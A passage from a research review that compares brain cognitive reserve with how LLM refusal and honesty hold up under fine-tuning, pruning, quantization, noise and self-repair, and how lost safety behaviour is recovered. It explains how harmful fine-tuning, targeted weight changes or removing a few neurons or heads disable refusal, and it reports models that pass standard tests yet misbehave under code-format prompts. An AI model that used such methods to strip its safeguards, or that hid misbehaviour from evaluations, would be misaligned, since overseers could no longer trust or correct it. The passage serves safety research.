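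Filtering protects much less against fine-tuning that targets a tendency, such as readiness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues took two models from Maini and colleagues, an ordinary one and one pretrained on text without toxic and harmful material, and fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary one, and it was easier to sway with a prompt containing several examples of compliance. They did not test the model pretrained with the full set of rewritten text, refusals and moral education, so its resistance to harmful fine-tuning is unknown.

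O'Brien and colleagues propose that the difference comes from how much a model has to learn. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and a model that never saw them has to learn it piece by piece. Complying with a request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from a few examples. If they are right, success at keeping dangerous facts out of a model is little evidence that pretraining can make refusal last.

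### Early starts and early endings

The findings on timing seem to conflict. Lu and colleagues found that a block of safety text lost its protective effect if a block of ordinary web text followed it. But Sam and colleagues got good results with safety material that began a fifth of the way through pretraining, and *Alignment Pretraining* found a lasting benefit from good examples spread throughout pretraining.

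Much of the conflict disappears once we consider when the safety text ended as well as when it began. In both of the latter studies, it continued until pretraining finished, so a model that started at 0% had seen safety text both early and recently. Of these studies, only the one by Lu and colleagues gave a model safety text and then took it away, so only it can show whether early safety learning lasts without repetition, and in their small model it did not.

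The theory of specialised features suggests why mixing safety text with ordinary text might work better than training on them in separate blocks. During a block of safety text, the model isn't trained to predict ordinary text, so it can adapt by changing features that both kinds of text use. The next block of ordinary text then reverses those changes. When the two are mixed, each update depends on both, which favours features that don't interfere with each other. No one has tested this explanation on refusal.

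It also leaves some results unexplained. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the effect of good examples in the final billion tokens lasted through post-training almost as well as that of far more examples spread throughout pretraining. Fine-tuning those models on 728 million tokens of harmless data barely changed their choices, but 500 million tokens of web text erased the protection that Lu and colleagues measured. This difference could arise because the *Alignment Pretraining* models were about seven times as large, because they had already been through post-training, or because the two studies measured different behaviours.

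A better test would give four groups of models the same amount of safety text at different times. One group would get it in a block near the start of pretraining, one in a block at the end, one spread evenly throughout, and one only in post-training. If evenly spread text protected refusal better than text at the end, early learning would have a benefit beyond that of recent practice. If the block near the start also helped, even after hundreds of billions of tokens of other text, the effect would begin to resemble that of schooling.

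## Do safety behaviours fade or collapse when weights are pruned, rounded or perturbed?

Pruning, quantization and random noise change a model's weights without teaching it anything, so they resemble brain injury more closely than fine-tuning does.

### Graceful degradation

In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists began to model the mind with small artificial neural networks. Such a network spreads each memory over many connections, so deleting a few usually makes it slightly worse at everything rather than erasing any one memory. Researchers called this graceful degradation, an engineering term for machines that keep working at a reduced level when parts fail.

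Some researchers then deliberately damaged networks to imitate patients. Hinton and Shallice (1991) did this for reading problems after brain damage, and Rogers and colleagues (2004) did it for semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what words and things mean. These patients lose unfamiliar knowledge before familiar knowledge, and the ability to name an object before the ability to recognise it. Wang and Bagci (2026) recount in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* that networks of only 100 to 300 units reproduced these patterns wherever the researchers damaged them. This suggested that the order of loss depends on what a network has learned rather than where it is damaged.

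Later work used bigger networks that classify images. Lusch, Weholt and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling cognitive deficits following neurodegenerative diseases and traumatic brain injuries*, set random shares of the weights to zero to imitate nerve fibres that no longer carry signals. In one example, the confidence of a digit-reading network in a handwritten "2" fell at about 12% damage, and it first misread the digit at 30%. A network that recognises objects first mislabelled a plain picture of a green pepper at 12% damage, but a cluttered picture of vegetables at 4%. Some of its mistakes were plausible, such as calling the pepper a Granny Smith apple. The effect of a given amount of damage varied greatly depending on which connections it hit.

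Whether a network's accuracy fades or collapses can depend on which connections are removed. Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, removed connections from small image networks in three orders. When they removed connections at random, accuracy declined gradually and reached its lowest point when about 80% were gone. When they removed the weakest first, losing 80% did little harm. When they removed the strongest first, accuracy reached its lowest point after only a few per cent were gone.

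### A shared order of failure

Wang and Bagci tested whether the old finding about the order of loss holds in language models. They damaged eight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, in up to seven ways each. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing whole layers. The other three, Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, are compression methods in practical use that choose what to change by its effect on sample text. Wanda and SparseGPT prune weights, and GPTQ quantizes them. At each level of damage, the models attempted 16 tasks, including addition, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word and several public exams.

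Raw scores would make the tasks hard to compare, because guessing earns 25% on a four-choice exam and nothing when the model has to write the answer itself. Wang and Bagci therefore calculate the share of ability that remains above chance:

c = (accuracy after damage − chance) / (accuracy before damage − chance)

They then fit a simple law to these shares:

c = exp(−n · h(d))

Here d is the dose, such as the size of the noise. The function h(d) is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of the task, which is the same at every dose. The model's overall rate of decline depends on h(d), and the order in which tasks decline depends on n.

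Suppose a sturdy task has n = 0.5 and a fragile one has n = 2.

| Damage strength *h* | Ability left, sturdy task | Ability left, fragile task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 37% |
| 1 | 61% | 14% |
| 2 | 37% | 2% |

If the sturdy task is a four-choice exam on which the intact model scores 85%, then at h = 1 the model still scores 25 + 0.61 × 60, or about 61%, while its performance on the fragile task has almost disappeared. The values of n measured under noise and under pruning will correlate if both kinds of damage affect the tasks in the same order, and disagree otherwise.

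Within a model, tasks that were fragile under one kind of random damage tended to be fragile under another, with a median correlation of 0.90. Fragility under random damage also correlated with fragility under the three compression methods, at 0.875, even though compression is targeted rather than random. The law explained 70% to 95% of the variation for each model and type of damage.

### Small margins and rare facts

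Tasks failed earlier when the intact model scored the right answer above the best wrong one by a smaller margin. This margin explained a median of 63% of the variation in fragility. Accuracy before damage predicted fragility less well in six of the seven models compared, so task difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern.

Wang and Bagci's explanation is that damage disturbs each margin by a random amount, and an answer survives as long as its margin is bigger than the disturbance. Survival then depends only on the ratio of margin to disturbance, so the exponential law can hold for every task and dose only if n is proportional to the margin raised to some negative power. In their data that power was close to −2, which makes a task with half the margin about four times as fragile, like the fragile task in the table.

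By the same argument, h grows with the square of the disturbance, so a smooth decline can look like a plateau followed by a drop when plotted against the size of the noise. For example, if the noise gives h = 0.05, the fragile task loses 10% of its ability. Doubling the noise raises h to 0.2 and the loss to 33%, and doubling it again raises h to 0.8 and the loss to 80%.

It also complicates the search for reserve, because a low n may reflect nothing more than a head start in margin.

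Within a task, damaged models lost rare facts first. Wang and Bagci counted how often each country and its capital appear together in a large public collection of training text. Among the capitals that a model knew before damage, those in more frequent pairs survived more damage, and this held in all eight models (median correlation 0.42). Frequency hardly mattered (0.08) when the answer was a code given in the prompt, which the model didn't have to recall. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually named a more common one, just as patients' mistakes drift towards familiar answers.

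Fragility also depended on the form of the answer. Writing an answer was 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, writing it inside a short piece of code was 2.5 times as fragile, and writing it twice was 8 times as fragile. In the last two cases, most of the extra failures contained the right answer but broke the required format.

### Where the pattern fails, and whether refusal follows it

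The order did not hold everywhere. Under GPTQ, each model's order matched its own order under random damage, but the median correlation across models was only 0.095, compared with more than 0.92 for each pruning method. In tests with long answers (step-by-step reasoning, programming, following instructions and calling software functions), only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place in the order when the damage changed from noise to pruning. This was below the 75% threshold Wang and Bagci had set in advance, and they limit their claims to short answers.

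None of the 16 tasks involves refusing a request or admitting ignorance, so extending the law to safety behaviours is a conjecture. The law might apply to refusals because they also depend on a margin. If it does, a damaged model should stop refusing borderline requests first, and should keep refusing familiar types of harmful request longer than unusual ones. However, a refusal is the start of a free-form reply, which is closer to the long answers that did not fit the law.

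Two studies of quantization support the part about margins. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats the effect of quantization as random noise on a model's decisions. It studies reward models, which score answers during preference training. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a decision with margin m flips with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ)

with Φ as in the earlier example of refusal margins. A margin of one σ flips 16% of the time, and a margin of three σ about once in 700. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 89% of the flipped decisions had margins under two σ. The formula did worse for chat models acting as judges. For one of them it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, and 37.6% did.

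The other study concerns refusal itself. According to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Razan and Shivam compared random noise with real rounding and found that a model's weakest refusals were the ones that failed. Noise again predicted fewer flips than rounding caused.

### Refusal under random noise

The best-known experiment on how noise affects refusal found a collapse. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) took four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights each, moved the weights progressively further in random directions, and counted how many of 80 harmful requests the models complied with. Refusal held steady for small moves, then dropped almost all at once past a certain distance. Peng and colleagues call the stable region a safety basin. General ability declined gradually from the start.

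Refusals were detected by searching for stock phrases, so gibberish could have counted as compliance, but this is unlikely to explain the result because the models still wrote fluently when compliance was high. On a larger set of 520 requests, the four intact models each complied with between 1 and 13, so they looked about equally safe. Averaged over the whole range of noise, however, Llama-3 was the safest and Vicuna the least safe. The models with better averages also tended to stay safer after fine-tuning.

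Adding noise to a model's weights can make it safer against some attacks. Attackers sometimes use a search program to find a string of text that makes one particular model comply with a harmful request. Peng and colleagues found that slight changes to the weights made many of these prompts fail, presumably because the search had fitted them closely to the original weights.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with newer models and added tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. It found basins for all of these, so refusal is not the only ability that drops sharply. In a Llama and a Qwen model, refusal withstood as much noise as general knowledge, while programming failed at lower noise levels. In a Mistral model, refusal failed at a much lower noise level than general knowledge.

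The edge looks sharp when each answer is marked right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues instead measured the probability of the right answer, the curve became smooth, as it would if margins shrank steadily. They think shrinking margins don't fully explain the basins, because inside them a model often changed the wording of its answers and still got them right. But this could also happen if a model had a large margin on the choice between refusing and complying and tiny margins on the choice of words, because weak noise would then change only the wording.

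Both studies found wider basins in larger models, which fits the idea of brain reserve. Neither compared models pretrained on richer and poorer text. However, Chen and colleagues found that training a model to withstand random noise reduced later forgetting. Watts and colleagues found a similar effect with sharpness-aware pretraining.

A wide basin offers little protection against targeted damage. Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction in which to move the weights and found that even a small step that way ruined every ability they tested. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful data moved the model in a direction that quickly destroyed refusal but left mathematics and programming intact.

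### Refusal under quantization

Rounding weights to eight bits has little effect on refusal, and the damage usually becomes serious at two or three bits. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested six models with up to 7 billion weights at seven levels of precision, using another language model to judge which replies were refusals. In GGUF, a common family of formats, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 percentage points at four bits or above. The largest change was 8.2 points at three bits and 16.4 at two, which looks like graceful degradation.

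Two other four-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to decide how to round, gave very different results. The largest changes were 57 and 51 points by the same judge's count. On a separate measure of refusal, seven of the 11 models compressed this way refused 12 to 68 points less often. Their text quality stayed about level or improved, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the drop in refusals. The worst case was the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion weights.

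A related experiment rounds the KV cache, the numbers a model stores about earlier words as it writes, and leaves the weights unchanged. Engineers compress this cache to save space. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports the share of 320 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Uncompressed | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
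| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

Gemma's safety behaviour collapses under rounding, while DeepSeek's fades. The number of bits is a misleading measure of how coarsely the weights are rounded, but correcting for this makes Gemma's collapse more striking. With evenly spaced values, going from eight bits to four makes the gaps between them 17 times as wide, and Gemma's refusal did not decline. Going from three bits to two makes the gaps only 2.3 times as wide, yet most of its refusals disappeared. At two bits a model may also have lost much of its competence, so nonsense may have replaced some of the missing refusals.

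Many individual responses changed in both directions, which the averages don't show. At four bits, Mistral's refusal rate fell by only two points, but the model complied with 20% of the requests it had refused before, so it must have started refusing almost as many others.

### Whether rounding acts like random damage

Kaya asked whether rounding affects refusal through the amount of damage or through its exact pattern. The study rounded three models with 3 to 4 billion weights to four bits. Two of them changed, in opposite directions. After rounding, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal), down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B changed only when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. It then continued into harmful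 content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% before rounding, and Kaya's own labels suggest a larger increase.

For each of these two models, Kaya took the rounding error (the difference between the rounded and original weights) and made six random versions of the same size by shuffling it or replacing it with noise. These versions moved compliance up or down by several points, but the average change was close to zero. Kaya then applied the real error at half size, at double size and with its sign reversed.

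At these small error sizes, compliance changed almost linearly with the error, so refusal neither collapsed nor held steady. Each unit of the real error raised compliance by 4.6 points in the Qwen model and lowered it by 7.2 points in the Llama model, and reversing the error tended to reverse the effect. At half the error's normal size, the Llama model already complied 5.8 points less often, though its predictions of ordinary text had hardly changed.

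So the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on refusal, even when the change isn't targeted. This probably explains why studies of quantization disagree. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B refused over 20 points less often after either AWQ or GPTQ. In Kaya's tests of the same model, AWQ made no clear difference and GPTQ made it comply about five points less often. The two studies used different prompts and different quantized copies, each with its own rounding error. One quantized copy per model is therefore too few to test reserve, and averaging over many random perturbations would be safer.

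Part of the reported damage comes from errors in how refusals are counted. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, rounded the weights of eight models, each with under 2 billion weights, to four bits. Refusal of harmful requests fell significantly in four of the models, by as much as 18.5 points. On average, a search for refusal phrases found a drop of 4.7 points, but after correction against human labels, harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points. An earlier version of the search had missed two-thirds of the refusals in a hand-labelled sample, some because the model used a curly apostrophe where the phrase list had a straight one.

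### Truthfulness and confidence

Truthfulness changed less than refusal in the same small models. Abbas and colleagues found that rounding to four bits did not significantly change any of the eight models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The largest difference was 1.3 points.

On a second test, in which the model chooses between a correct and an invented answer, three models improved significantly and three got significantly worse. Those results depend heavily on the scoring method. For one model, quantization seemed to raise accuracy by 9.8 points under one method and lower it by 13.6 points under another. Changes in calibration had no consistent direction either.

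In both tests, the model only has to pick from given answers. Wang and Bagci's results are less reassuring, although they concern heavier damage. Damaged models gave fluent wrong answers in the requested form, and their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. As an honest model loses knowledge, its confidence should fall as fast as its accuracy. But the models were always asked for an answer, so the results do not show whether a damaged model would admit ignorance if it had the chance.

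### How few components refusal depends on

Random and targeted damage have such different effects partly because refusal depends on a small part of the network. Wei and colleagues showed this in 2024 by scoring neurons separately on harmful and harmless prompts, then removing those that mattered for refusal. According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), which summarises this and similar studies, removing 1% to 5% of the neurons can badly weaken refusal while leaving general ability almost unchanged. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites work that traces refusal in Llama models to about 50 attention heads, and another study in which a single neuron was enough to bypass it.

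Concentrating a behaviour in fewer components makes the effect of random damage less predictable, though no worse on average. In a network of 1,000 components where refusal depends on five, removing 50 at random would miss all five about 77% of the time and leave refusal unharmed. Otherwise it would remove at least one and might do a lot of harm. If refusal depended equally on 500 components, the same damage would nearly always remove about 5% of them. Someone who knew which five components mattered could disable refusal by removing only those.

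Ordinary pruning falls between these extremes because it removes weights that seem unimportant, but usually judges importance on general text. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) pruned three models with 7 to 14 billion weights by 30%. When the method spared the components that matter for refusal, refusal rates were up to 50% higher than with the standard version, using the same amount of compute. Pruning can also make a model refuse more often, which is hard to match with anything in brain disease. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing weights linked to unsafe answers raised a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%.

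How concentrated refusal is within a model depends partly on post-training. Nguyen and colleagues gave three pretrained models, each with 8 or 9 billion weights, three kinds of safety training: plain examples of good answers, examples that reason about the request before answering, and a form of preference training. They then swapped the internal activity of one component at a time between harmful and harmless prompts to measure how much each component affected refusal.

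In the Llama model, a single attention head had the largest effect after plain training, and it worked against refusal. Training with reasoning shifted most of the influence to one late feed-forward block, a part of the network that processes each token separately. Preference training spread it over many such blocks. In the Gemma model, plain training and preference training spread refusal evenly, but training with reasoning did not. No method gave the same result in all three models, so the network's design or pretraining must matter too.

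The two Gemma versions in which refusal was spread evenly wrongly refused 36.0% and 31.6% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 0.8% for the version trained with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues did not prune these models or add noise to their weights, so they did not test whether refusal would fade in the evenly spread versions and collapse in the others. *Addition by Subtraction* tries to spread refusal out directly. Its method removes some of the neurons that refusal depends on, trains the model to refuse again, and repeats the cycle so that other neurons come to support refusal.

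## Can a damaged network compensate, and can lost safety behaviour be recovered?

Compensation, one of the proposed mechanisms of cognitive reserve, has a counterpart in language models called self-repair. When someone removes one part of a network, other parts make up for it within the same computation, without any change to the remaining weights.

### The Hydra effect

Each part of a language model adds to a running total that determines the score, or logit, of every possible next word. Researchers can calculate how much one attention head adds directly to a word's score, then disable the head and see how far the score falls. If the fall is smaller than the head's direct contribution, something else has made up the difference.

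In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether a damaged network can compensate, using a model with 7 billion weights and 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with output from a different prompt. A later attention layer often added more to the score of the model's preferred answer than it had before. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

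This model had trained without dropout, so the earlier theory that dropout gets networks used to missing parts can't explain how it compensates. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can work without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families after disabling single heads on ordinary text. They measured it as

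self-repair = change in the word's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 logits and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 logits. On average the repair was incomplete, and it varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the score ended up higher than before the head was disabled.

Part of the effect comes from rescaling. Before calculating its final scores, a model divides its internal activity by a measure of that activity's overall size. Disabling a head usually shrinks the activity, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution counts for more. By a rough estimate, this alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda therefore warn that self-repair may be a by-product of how models work rather than a safeguard developed in training.

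### Less self-repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) asked whether self-repair changes with model size. They used unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They measured performance as the right name's score minus the wrong name's score.

Retrieval heads are attention heads that find the right name earlier in the sentence and raise its score. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word that the model is already about to repeat. When retrieval heads fail, copy-suppression heads have less to suppress and lower the score less, which offsets some of the damage. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two copy-suppression heads account for 39% of this self-repair on this task in GPT-2 small.

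Gupta and colleagues disabled retrieval heads and accounted for the result with an equation:

H = D − R − B − N

- *D*, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the disabled heads no longer make.
- *R*, the release, is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract than before.
- *B*, the backup response, is the net change in what all other heads and feed-forward blocks contribute.
- *N* is the effect of the final division.
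- *H*, the harm, is how much performance falls in the end.

At a deficit of 0.5 logits, a model with 410 million weights recovered about 0.37 through release and 0.18 through the other two terms. The total of 0.55 exceeded the deficit, so the harm was −0.05 and the model did slightly better than before the damage. A model with 12 billion weights recovered only about 0.12 in total, leaving a harm of 0.38.

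The proposed reason is that the small model has more suppression to release. Before any damage, its copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large model. Gupta and colleagues suspect that small models overshoot, favouring the right name too strongly in their middle layers then correcting this later, while large models reach the answer more directly. The four smaller models showed this overshoot when the researchers compared the right name with the wrong name, but not when they compared it with the average of all other words.

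Results for all six models, at a deficit of about 0.8 logits, show that suppression is only part of the explanation.

| Weights | Deficit *D* | Release *R* | Backup *B* | Final division *N* | Harm *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
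| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The models with 1 and 1.4 billion weights released almost no suppression but recovered fully through the backup response. In the three largest models, the backup response restored only about a fifth of the deficit.

However, the larger models could still respond. When the researchers stopped the main backup heads of the 12-billion-weight model from adjusting, harm rose by another 0.30 logits. That model had 34 such heads, compared with one in the 1-billion-weight model. Changes spread over so many heads may partly cancel out, but nobody has tested this explanation.

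Gupta and colleagues got a similar result when they quantized retrieval heads to four bits instead of disabling them. In the smallest model, 55% of the deficit reached the output, compared with 91% in the largest. In a second model family, the share rose from 41% to 98%.

Self-repair can also run out. After losing ten retrieval heads, the smallest model had released nearly all its suppression, and total repair had fallen to about 80% of the deficit. If self-repair masks early damage, a network could decline faster later, as Stern's theory predicts for people with high reserve.

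These findings may be compatible with the earlier evidence that larger models tolerate more noise and can lose a larger share of their attention heads, because a larger model could lose less from the same damage and still restore less of what it loses. The earlier studies applied similar amounts of damage, whereas Gupta and colleagues matched how much the models lost.

The evidence comes from one retrieval task with template sentences and does not cover refusal or honesty. All six models trained on the same text in the same order, so comparing them cannot show what richer pretraining would do. Because the amount of text was equal, the smallest model saw about 29 times as much text per weight as the largest, which might matter as much as size.

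### Retraining on a few good examples

Fine-tuning changes weights throughout a network. If some refusal behaviour is still missing afterwards, the network's self-repair was not enough to restore it. Someone outside the network must then notice the loss and repair it, using something such as examples of refusal or a copy of the old weights. If a very small repair is enough, fine-tuning may have left the ability to refuse intact but unused, which would fit the evidence that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests.

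Guo and colleagues found that ten examples of refusal reduced the attack success rate to zero in models that had lost their refusal after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Fifty refusal examples were enough for models fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples. Most scores on three tests of general ability changed by less than four percentage points during this repair, but one model lost 10.6 points on a test of yes-or-no questions.

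The repair restored refusal but not general ability. One Llama model's score on the MMLU exam had fallen from 66% to 31% during full fine-tuning, and the repair raised it by only two points. If refusal depends on a few shared internal directions, it may be easier both to lose and to restore.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) recovered lost safety behaviour with only one example, a refusal to explain how to get around security checks. They trained each damaged model on it ten times. The table gives attack success rates for models that had first been trained on 100 harmful examples.

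| Model | Original | After harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Models also recovered in further tests that used 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100. Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten passes, so model size made little difference. Models that had learned a useful skill, such as writing database queries, kept almost all of it. Adding more refusals made the models hardly any safer and began to damage the skill.

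The choice of example also mattered. For one Llama-2 model, a general refusal brought attack success to between 0% and 0.3%, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of general refusals to their gradients, the weight changes that an example produces in training. The gradient from one general refusal pointed in much the same directions as the average gradient over 256 safety examples, so training on that one example could have most of the effect of training on all 256.

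All three models in the table ended up complying less often than they did originally. They may simply have become more likely to refuse any request. The main tests could easily have missed this because they included no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Fast relearning is also limited evidence that the safety behaviour survived. If a model that had never learned to refuse could learn to do so from ten examples, the speed of recovery would show only that refusal is easy to learn. Both teams retrained models that had already had safety training, and did not compare them with models that had had none.

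A second test by Guo and colleagues has a similar weakness. They made fine-tuned Llama models begin every reply with a fixed refusal phrase, without changing any weights. Attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in a model with light extra safety training before the damage, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in one with much more. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the relevant knowledge survived. But Qi and colleagues found that such a phrase also works on a pretrained model with no safety training, so much of the effect may come from a model's ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently.

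Pruning gives better evidence, because removing neurons cannot teach a model anything. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), researchers removed neurons involved in reasoning from R1, a reasoning model, and safe behaviour returned. At least some of what R1 needed to behave safely must still have been in the model. The researchers then trained the full model to process harmful requests more like the pruned copy did.

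### When the repair is incomplete

Some repairs look better than they are. The broad misbehaviour seen in emergent misalignment seemed especially easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on a small number of correct answers suppressed it, even when they were on a different subject from the bad ones. The paper limits this claim to emergent misalignment.

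Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found the same. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, and about 40 examples of safe advice then removed most of the misbehaviour. The model stayed well behaved through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and risky advice could make a repaired model misbehave again, which showed that some of the apparent repair had come from the style of the answers.

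A repaired model can also behave well only on the usual tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which made them misbehave in general, and then trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Even after all 10,000 examples, models could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt asked for an answer formatted as code.

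Mixing the two kinds of data from the start had a similar effect. A version of GPT-4o whose training data was 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 22.3% of the time when it had to answer in a code template. So a model can retain either good or bad behaviour while showing the other.

How well retraining restores a model's safety also depends on how the safety was lost. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared several fine-tuning methods and found that retraining usually recovered only part of the lost safety and often made the models slightly less useful. Retraining occasionally made models even less safe if they had become unsafe through either of two methods, one of which was a form of preference training.

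### Restoring old weights

Anyone who has kept the original model can repair the new one without any examples of refusal. The simplest method, called WiSE-FT, blends the two sets of weights:

repaired weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × new weights

Setting α to 1 leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the fine-tuning and whatever the model learned from it. The difficulty is undoing the damage while keeping the new skill.

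Other methods restore only some of the weights. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a Llama-2 model complied with 15.4% of harmful requests after learning to write database queries. Resetting selected weights to their old values lowered this to 2.1%, while the model's query score fell from 99.4 to 96.8. Deleting the weights that seemed most harmful lowered compliance only to 10.8% and reduced the query score to 92.5. Both methods need some sample data to find the right weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Safe LoRA, which corrects only the layers whose changes depart most from the direction of the original safety training, and another method that transplants individual neurons from a safer reference model.

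Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, edit the change that training made to a model's weights. They subtract the old weights from the new ones and split each resulting table of numbers into patterns, ordered by strength. They assume that the few strong patterns carry the new skill and that the many weak ones are noise from training. Their method, DG-Hard, keeps only the patterns above a cutoff, which for a square table is about 2.86 times the median strength. If the strengths were 9, 4, 1.2, 1 and 0.8, the cutoff would be 3.4 and DG-Hard would keep only the first two patterns.

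The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, on seven tasks each, and then tested nine other abilities. Of the 126 resulting scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. DG-Hard recovered 81% of the losses on average and kept 73% of the gains, while blending recovered 76% and kept 56%. Both methods kept about 97% of performance on the fine-tuned task. In the worst case, training on medical questions cut a Qwen model's score in school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%, and DG-Hard recovered 88% of that loss.

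Refusal of harmful requests partly returned too, although the method uses no safety data.

| Model and fine-tuning task | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, resolving pronouns | 88.0% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama, web questions | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama, medical questions | 87.5% | 79.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen, resolving pronouns | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen, web questions | 97.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
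| Qwen, medical questions | 95.0% | 99.5% | 91.5% |

In the four cases where refusal had fallen, the repair recovered 59% to 100% of the loss. It also reduced excessive refusal. Fine-tuning on web questions had raised the Qwen model's refusal of harmless requests from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the repair lowered it to 4.0%. In the last row, however, fine-tuning had made the model refuse more harmful requests, and the repair left it refusing fewer than before fine-tuning.

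Abro and Tahir conclude that the weak patterns cause much of the damage to refusal. But removing almost any part of the change would move a model back towards its old behaviour, and their safety tests did not include simple blending for comparison.

### Honesty, and help from outside the weights

A model can also regain lost behaviour without any change to its weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested this on honesty. Training on risky financial advice lowered the honesty score of a Llama model with 70 billion weights from 56.3% to 46.2% on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The researchers then added a pattern associated with honesty to the model's internal activity as it wrote, and its score rose to 79.4%.

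The pattern came from the original model, so the damaged one must still have represented honesty in a similar way. But the steering did more than undo the damage, because the score ended far above its level before the damage. Much of the other misbehaviour also remained, with misaligned answers, which had risen from none to 40.7%, falling only to 24.2%.

*HyperSafe* (2026) adds a small separate network that reads each prompt and triggers a refusal for harmful ones. The fine-tuned model answers the rest, with no change to its internal activity. This reduced harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1%, and performance on the fine-tuning task stayed within 1% on average. The fine-tuned model itself is no safer, so anyone who has its weights can run it without the added network.

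## Where does the comparison with the brain fail?

A developer who keeps a copy of a model can undo damage that would be permanent in a brain. Brains and language models also differ in other ways, and some of these differences weaken the idea of reserve much more than others.

### Fine-tuning has an objective

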